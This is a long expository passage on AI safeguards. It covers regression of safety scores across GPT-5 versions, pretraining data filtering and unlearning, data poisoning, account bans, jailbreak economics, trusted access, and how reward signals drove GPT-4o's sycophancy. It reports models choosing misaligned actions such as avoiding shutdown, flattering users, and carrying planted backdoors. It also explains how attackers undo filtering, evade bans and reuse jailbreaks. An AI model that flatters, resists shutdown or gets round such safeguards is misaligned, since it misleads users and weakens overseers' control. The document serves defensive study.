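OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) allows a partial check of whether an improvement lasts when nobody is trying to undo it, because it compares three versions of ChatGPT's faster model on the same tests. The table shows the share of replies that did not violate OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
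|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm, intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.6% |

Less than six weeks after the October update, the failure rate on psychosis, mania and delusions had risen from 5.6% to 11.7%. Failures on emotional reliance had nearly quadrupled, though from a very low level. Over the same period, the failure rate on known jailbreaks fell from 15% to 2.4%. OpenAI had released a new model, designed to be more conversational, and some of the mental health gains did not carry over to it, even though no attacker had worked to undo them.

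The decline may have been smaller in practice. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but both were inconclusive. The tests also changed. The same August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October report and 68.8% in November's, so scores from different reports can't be combined into a reliable trend.

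Scores recovered in later versions. In simulated long conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored GPT-5.1 Instant at 83.2%, GPT-5.2 Instant at 100% and GPT-5.3 Instant at 98.5%. Scores for emotional reliance rose from 94.5% to 95.2% and then 99.2%.

These results contradict the claim that gains without an opponent last by themselves, at least when a company keeps replacing its model. The claim is more plausible for a model that stays the same. Its replies to people in distress should become less safe only if those people's language or circumstances change, whereas its resistance to jailbreaks can fall because attackers learn. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods in response.

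The jailbreak scores in the table can't show that kind of decline, because they measure resistance to already known attacks. If a new model loses a mental health gain, a company can recover it by repeating the old conversations and correcting the model, since future users will probably say similar things. Repeating old jailbreaks will show whether an old weakness has returned, but an attacker who knows that those methods no longer work will try something else. To test the claim directly, researchers could keep one model unchanged for a year and regularly test it on new conversations from people in distress and new attacks.

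## Removing dangerous material from training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who gets past the refusals can reach it. If developers filter that material out of the training data, the model may never acquire the knowledge. Usually nobody is trying to evade the filter, because most authors wrote their documents before it existed and for unrelated reasons. Opponents act later, when they try to give the model the material that was filtered out.

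### How filtering works

The developer defines the unwanted material, scores every document against that definition, removes those that score above a threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. To measure the effect, the developer also trains a matching model on the unfiltered data. The filtered model should score lower on questions about the removed subject and about the same on everything else.

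O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and used a public test of related but fairly harmless biology as a safer stand-in for that knowledge. An AI model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on those subjects, and the researchers flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Around 92% of documents passed without further review. A classifier could then examine the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main collection.

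Testing for missing knowledge was difficult. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original four-option test, where random guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. They also ran a version in which models could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general abilities did not appear to decline.

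An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores on standard tests of useful abilities did not drop significantly.

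Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in tests can fail in actual use. The best of the several classifiers they compared on artificial documents was a large model given written rules. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. The filter failed even though no one had disguised documents to get past it.

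Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, since a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They filtered out medical content rather than weapons content, because models small enough for the experiment could not learn much about weapons. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computing.

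The effect of filtering grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging for developers of larger systems, though the most capable models are far larger than those tested.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to recover

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so a little further training can undo the refusals, as happens with open-weight models. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which requires suitable documents as well as computing power.

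O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models remained resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas others' attempts to add resistance after the main training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had the right documents.

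Those documents may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used belongs to a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something comparable. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured how good the data would have to be. The computing is like a spammer's domain name, which costs almost nothing to replace, but the data may be more like the spammer's bank account.

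Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict features of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But viral protein sequences are mostly public, and further training on them restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

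An opponent may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models did well on biology questions. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breakers, the training method mentioned earlier for resisting jailbreaks, made the models much worse at using the passages. No tested combination of defences withstood an opponent who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

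O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. This argument is more convincing for an expert than for a novice who needs the passage explained. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could filter the training data for the model everyone uses, then give trusted scientists access to a library of the missing documents.

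### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It costs much less than retraining from scratch, and a developer can use it when a danger is discovered after training. One common method, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve its response to other text.

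Unlearning methods usually remove knowledge only superficially, so further training can restore it. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the tested methods withstood 200 additional training steps. A newer method, described in *BLADE* (2026), also became less effective after a single pass through the material it was supposed to have removed.

Unlearning can also fail without an opponent. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training an unlearned model on separate, harmless data can bring back the forgotten content. A business that adapts such a model to its own documents could undo the safeguard by accident. Filtering held up better when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The filtered models regained no dangerous knowledge, while circuit breakers quickly stopped working. A company that controls the model can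 repeat the unlearning after each adaptation, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

Developers can also combine the two approaches during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model's predictions of medical papers up to the level of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

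| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it, million tokens | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 | 20 |

Suppression during training was by far the hardest to undo, and its advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. The measure is also based on how well a model predicts medical papers, an ability that may recover sooner than the ability to answer medical questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model scored below the document-filtered model throughout a longer attack, but ended level with the token-filtered model.

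Roland and colleagues keep dangerous knowledge available to some users by adding small modules to a model and training each mainly on one sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Switching a module off removes most of that subject, and the remaining model resisted a short attempt at retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. A company could then serve a virologist and an anonymous user from the same model instead of training two. This protection depends on controlling who can switch the modules on.

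### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best when a harm depends on specialised facts that appear in few documents and have few harmless uses. Some knowledge about biological weapons fits this description, although it overlaps with what people need to know to make vaccines. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

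Fraud and harassment are poor candidates for data removal. A scam message needs clear writing, a plausible story and some understanding of what people want, all of which a model also needs for honest correspondence. A model trained without any examples of scams would still have those skills, and would be useless without them. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because finding a flaw in software is the first step both in exploiting it and in repairing it.

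O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise scientific facts, but not from being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, since neither requires exact knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

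It is hard to tell how far companies have adopted filtering. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, says in the same article that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

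### Toxic text and stories about AI

Developers also filter data to prevent harm that no one is trying to cause, such as a chatbot insulting a user who asked an ordinary question. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at recognising it. That is a serious drawback if the developer wants to use the model to moderate comments or detect abuse.

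Toxic examples may make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but further training reduced their toxicity more easily. The researchers think this is because the models had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Too much toxic text appeared to reverse the benefit.

Removing knowledge again seems to have a different effect from removing toxic text. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. They suggest that a model can easily learn to decline a subject whose vocabulary it has hardly seen. Toxic messages mostly use familiar words, so a model can't recognize them this way. However, the model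 whose training data had entire medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filters can also remove harmless writing by or about minorities. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites research from 2021 in which removing toxic text marginalised dialects and mentions of minority groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters using sentences from the web. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they overstate the share of all such mentions that a developer would lose.

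Two student annotators reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone's judgement. Still, when a filter removes this much acceptable text, the damage goes unnoticed because people don't learn that a sentence about them is missing from a training set, whereas someone whose post disappears can complain to the platform.

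Some researchers have tried removing text about AI itself, on the theory that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines may learn to act like them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and had them choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action, the one contrary to its developers' intentions, 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%, although those documents made up only about 1% of the training data.

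The benefit also appeared on questions the researchers had written no matching documents for, and it survived later safety training. But choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a model would act on real tasks. Tice and colleagues also found, similarly to the work on toxicity, that a model given extra stories about misbehaving AI chose more misaligned actions at first, but fewer than the unfiltered model after safety training. A developer can't assume that removing bad examples will improve behaviour, and has to test the finished model.

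### When the opponent supplies the data

Much training data comes from websites where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an opponent plants documents that teach a model unwanted behaviour. This can create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The filter then has an adaptive opponent, because the poisoner wants the documents to get through.

Researchers had often assumed that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents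 needed stayed roughly the same.

A fixed number of documents becomes harder to find as the collection grows. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to succeed, and the developer's collection holds a billion documents. A random sample of a million would contain only one poisoned document on average. From that sample, the developer could accurately estimate how much ordinary toxic text the collection contains, but would learn almost nothing about the poison. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, the opponent would have to plant about 100,000 to get 1,000 through, or far fewer after learning which ones the filter misses.

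Screening can also fail when it judges each example separately. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor once clean examples were added. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models still learned to misbehave after harmful actions were removed from their training data. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as the data, but an ordinary test will miss a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

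## Identity checks, account bans and fast repair

Data filtering, refusal training and classifiers affect what a model produces. A company can also act against the person using the model, by closing an account or asking for proof of identity, and it can limit how long a successful attack keeps working. These controls deter opponents by making them spend time and money on new accounts and new attacks. But a person in crisis isn't running an operation that the company could disrupt, and losing an account may only cut that person off from help.

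### What each control costs an attacker

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss misuse that is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

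Usage monitoring looks for patterns across an account's history or across related accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious accounts and trained staff review them in context. If OpenAI bans a user, it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

| Control | Effect on the attacker | Common reply |
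|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Riskier to make many attempts or run a long project | Spread the work over several accounts |
| Account bans | Costlier, because each ban requires a replacement | Open or steal another account, or change provider |
| Identity checks | Costlier and riskier to open accounts | Use stolen credentials or buy access from a reseller |
| Restricted access | Harder to reach the riskiest abilities | Use a weaker or open-weight model, or break into an approved account |
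| Rate limits | Slower to search for a jailbreak or use one heavily | Use more accounts |
| Bounties | Riskier to rely on a jailbreak that somebody else may report | Keep the method private or sell it elsewhere |
| Rapid patching | Less time to profit from each jailbreak | Alter the jailbreak or find another |

Some of these replies weaken several controls at once. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions. An account used for one session has little history to monitor, and its owner loses little when OpenAI closes it.

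Rate limits hinder people most when they need many answers. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, collected Claude's answers to help train Alibaba's own models. At their peak, they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have forced them to maintain about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace. The same limit would barely slow someone who needed 100 attempts to get one dangerous answer.

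A bounty rewards people who report a jailbreak to the company. It works best when the reward exceeds what the finder could earn by selling or using the method, but the company can't be sure that the finder will stop using it. Anthropic describes an extortionist who broke into two companies and claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Those bounties were for software flaws, but someone who reports a jailbreak could also use it until the company fixes it. Companies can avoid some of this risk by working with trusted testers. Davies says the UK AI Security Institute has reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped fix them.

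### What a seven-hour jailbreak is worth

At $100 an hour, the seven hours that the UK institute's experts needed to find a jailbreak come to $700, however many people use it. If U people use it each day for L days, the search cost per person per day is

$700 / (U × L).

| What happens | People | Days | Search cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder shares it and it works for a month | 1,000 | 30 | 2.3 cents |
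| The finder shares it at once and the company fixes it after a day | 1,000 | 1 | 70 cents |
| The company fixes it after a day and closes the account before the finder can share it | 1 | 1 | $700 |

If the company closes the account but doesn't fix the weakness, the attacker can open another account, perhaps for $5, and use the same jailbreak. If it fixes the weakness but leaves the account open, the attacker has to spend another $700 to find a new jailbreak. The account is therefore cheap to replace, like a spammer's domain name, and the jailbreak is closer to the spammer's bank account.

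To keep access for a month despite daily fixes, the finder would need 30 jailbreaks, which would take 210 hours and cost $21,000. Most individuals would give up, but a service with 1,000 customers could cover the cost by charging each one $21. If the company also closed all 1,000 accounts every day, replacing them at $5 each would add $150,000 a month. Account bans may therefore cost a commercial service more than jailbreak fixes do, if the company can find all the accounts.

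These calculations assume that every search takes seven hours. An attacker who can get round a fix with a small change will need less time, and a fix that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks will make the next search longer. The company also has to notice a jailbreak before it can fix it, which may take much longer than a day if the attacker makes few requests. A fix can't take back answers the attacker already has, so someone who needs only one set of instructions may have them before the company responds.

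### What banned users did next

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That report and Anthropic's describe several opponents who carried on after a company acted against them.

| Opponent | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A platform giving virologists covert access to AI models | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | It regained access within days |
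| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | It quickly moved its traffic to a second pool |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Anthropic put stronger cybersecurity safeguards on Fable | It moved to an older Claude model and another US company's model |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | It returned to ChatGPT and also used other companies' video tools |
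| The group behind "A2Z", another influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | Anthropic found a linked operation on Claude in 2025 |
| A Chinese influence operation on X | OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts | Some of its X accounts kept posting |

The virology platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic began investigating after a classifier blocked a request about research that could make a virus more dangerous. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the platform's traffic, and told governments and other AI companies. Within weeks, the operator was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began using more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse, and the virus research continued.

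Safeguards can make the work harder even when they don't stop it. Anthropic found another researcher, also in an unsupported region, who was using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Its classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest available. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. Zhipu likewise gave up on Fable because the safeguards had degraded its results. Both opponents switched to alternatives, but they didn't get Anthropic's best model to do the work.

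Stolen credentials are harder to handle because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines who pays. According to Anthropic, one political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Cancelling a key stops the thief from using it, but also interrupts the customer's service until the customer installs a new key.

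An opponent may also manage without the company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead anyway. The reports also described a wider effort that used AI models running on the operators' own computers, which no company can cut off by closing an account.

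Companies can trace opponents more easily when they share what they find. OpenAI connected the group behind A2Z to the operation on Claude because Anthropic had published details. Google published its own tracker of attempts to copy models in 2026. Microsoft reported in July on a method of stealing data that, according to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group had also used while misusing Claude. An opponent who can change provider within minutes must then also change infrastructure and habits, or the next company may recognise them.

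These reports describe only what companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, which are only a subset of the accounts the company banned. The number of bans is also weak evidence of how many abusive accounts a company missed. A company that bans 1,000 abusive accounts has missed 250 if it catches 80% of them, but 9,000 if it catches 10%.

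The evidence on returning users has the same weakness. A company learns that a banned group has returned only if it or somebody else detects the group again. If it finds nothing, the group may have given up or become better at hiding. The table shows that determined opponents can return quickly, but not what share of banned users do.

### Access for verified users

Cybersecurity filters also obstruct people who protect computer systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* gives the example of a researcher who needs to reproduce a known flaw to fix it. In a trusted-access scheme, the company checks who the user is and then relaxes some safeguards.

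OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, the ordinary model refused to write a working demonstration of a published flaw. The same model wrote one for a verified defender, but refused to test it on a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI initially offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, carried out the test. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the levels differ more in what the model refuses than in its capabilities.

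By November 2026 OpenAI had renamed the scheme Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key makes an approved account harder to steal, which matters because Anthropic has seen criminals try to reach restricted models through suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

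Legitimate researchers face several other problems. OpenAI's help page says that Daybreak is not available in every region, and that support staff cannot overturn or explain a failed identity check. Approved users may still get refusals, and Daybreak Blue, the lower of the two access levels, does not reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also removed some people's access after a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

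Even a fairly accurate check can turn away many more honest applicants than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, and the check rejects 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It will reject nine dangerous applicants and about 500 honest ones. The remaining dangerous applicant will get a model that refuses less, so the company still has to monitor approved users.

Anthropic argues that trusted-access schemes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities in biology. In one case it describes, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the study aimed to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone make one more dangerous. A classifier can't determine from the text alone which purpose such a request serves.

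But it is unclear how much an identity check would add. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Some may not have known what their research was ultimately for. Checking a scientist's name would not reveal that purpose, though knowing their institution might help. A rule based on institutions would also exclude independent researchers and scientists in unsupported countries, whatever their reasons.

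### When the person at risk owns the account

A ban can protect other people from a user who plans to attack them, because it takes away a tool, and the company may also call the police. If the user is the one in danger, a ban removes whatever support the chatbot was giving, including referrals to crisis lines. The user may then turn to a service with weaker safeguards, and the company can no longer see whether the danger is growing.

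In August 2025, OpenAI handled threats to others and self-harm differently. It sent suspected plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who could ban accounts or refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A few weeks later, it changed this policy for minors. *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18* reports that if an underage user imagined suicidal scenarios, OpenAI would try to contact the parents or, in particularly severe cases, the local police.

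For adults, OpenAI still appears to treat self-harm differently from threats to others. In its April 2026 account of its policy, it mentions notifying the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. The company says its criteria are flexible because a user may not state the target, method and time of an attack. For self-harm, it describes crisis lines, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases.

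OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The figure isn't broken down, so it doesn't show how many referrals involved minors at risk of suicide or how many prevented violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

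The difference in scale is one reason to keep the routes separate. If OpenAI referred 1% of the roughly 1.35 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make about 13,500 police referrals a week, nearly 70 times as many as it made in the whole quarter. People might also stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expected the police to come, which would make the people at greatest risk harder to identify.

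A person close to the user may be better placed to help. With OpenAI's parental controls, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress. The parents can't read the conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar option for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) says OpenAI may alert this person if the user discusses self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.

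Both features are optional, and *OpenAI introduces new ‘Trusted Contact’ safeguard for cases of possible self-harm* notes that a user can have several accounts. A fraudster might open a second account to escape a ban, while a person in distress might use an account that has no trusted contact. Alerts can also fail after people have set them up, according to a report covered by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. These failures can happen without anyone trying to evade the system, so the remedy is to test the whole chain from the first message to the parent's phone.

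Rules written for attackers can also catch people in distress. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that users who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. Someone who rewords a question about suicide after a refusal could look much like a person testing a jailbreak, which is a good reason for a human to review the case before the company closes the account.

Milder responses can help to separate people who will stop from people who won't. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI may warn people who seek sexual abuse images of children, suspend them temporarily, and permanently remove them for repeated violations. OpenAI says its new interventions also direct people towards help. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that show a fixation on violence. The person can still return for help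 after a conversation is ended, although someone in crisis may experience it as a rejection.

### Releasing slowly and repairing faults

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group before everyone else. When there is no opponent, the first group should resemble the other users. Suppose a fault makes one conversation in 100,000 dangerous. If the first group has 10 million conversations, about 100 will be dangerous, enough to reveal the fault if the company looks for it. Releasing the model to everyone at once might produce a billion conversations and 10,000 dangerous ones.

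The company learns much less about attackers from the first group of users, because attackers may not be in it or may save their best methods for the full release. When the danger comes from misuse, the company should instead choose trustworthy people as the first users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders can then use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities.

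It can make sense to keep a jailbreak secret until a fix is ready, but this is rarely necessary for an accidental fault. Patients and families won't exploit the fault, and disclosing it lets other companies check their own products. Users often don't notice accidental faults, such as a missing crisis banner, so the company has to review conversations itself to find them.

Delaying a repair can matter more when a jailbreak is spreading than when a fault is accidental. Suppose an accidental fault harms 100 people a day, while the number of people using a jailbreak starts at one and doubles every day. If the company repairs both after three days, the fault will have harmed 300 people and the jailbreak will have had seven person-days of use. If it waits ten days, the fault will have harmed 1,000 people and the jailbreak will have had 1,023 person-days of use. The extra week roughly triples the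 harm from the fault but multiplies the use of the jailbreak by almost 150.

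## Pressure that comes from training and product metrics

An accidental fault usually harms people at a steady rate until somebody repairs it. But some faults become more common with each new version of a model because the company's own methods favour them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and product teams keep the versions that users rate best. If the scores or ratings favour a harmful behaviour, the company is optimising for something it doesn't want.

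### How a small bias grows

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to assess a business plan that has a serious flaw. The chatbot can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. A grader compares pairs of these replies and prefers the one with praise 55% of the time. If the company used this grader only to compare finished models, the results would be slightly misleading.

Training applies the same preference again and again. In a simplified version, each round multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by 55/45, or about 1.22. If the model starts by giving agreeable replies 10% of the time, the odds after n rounds are

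(1/9) × (55/45)^n.

The model will be agreeable half the time after 11 rounds and 99% of the time after 34. The grader is no more biased than it was at the start, but the replies it scores higher have become steadily more common, so a company that watched only the scores would think the model was improving.

A spammer exploits a filter in much the same way, by trying variations and keeping those that succeed. The difference is that the spammer wants the result, whereas nobody in this example has to want flattery or even know that the grader has a weakness. A product team can produce the same effect without training the model if it repeatedly offers users two versions and builds on the one they prefer.

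### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

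OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

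A small change in weighting can reverse which replies training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and user ratings have 40%, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.72. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and further training will make flattery more common.

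Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the company's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' response and released the update.

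The A/B test was a poor check because it used some of the same information as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, to judge whether the model was better. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. A staged release can reveal an accidental fault, but only if the company checks something other than users' approval.

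The safety tests that could block a release had a different gap because they mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and did not directly block a release. When a company expects danger to come from attackers, it can easily overlook a fault that its users like.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure reached many people.

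The explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not report how much each change contributed. The system prompt may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker compared what he said were the prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. Fortune also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy.

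OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy in its release tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It later trained its models against the related problem of emotional reliance.

### Why models guess

Hallucinations are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces them to two causes, only one of which involves a flawed measure.

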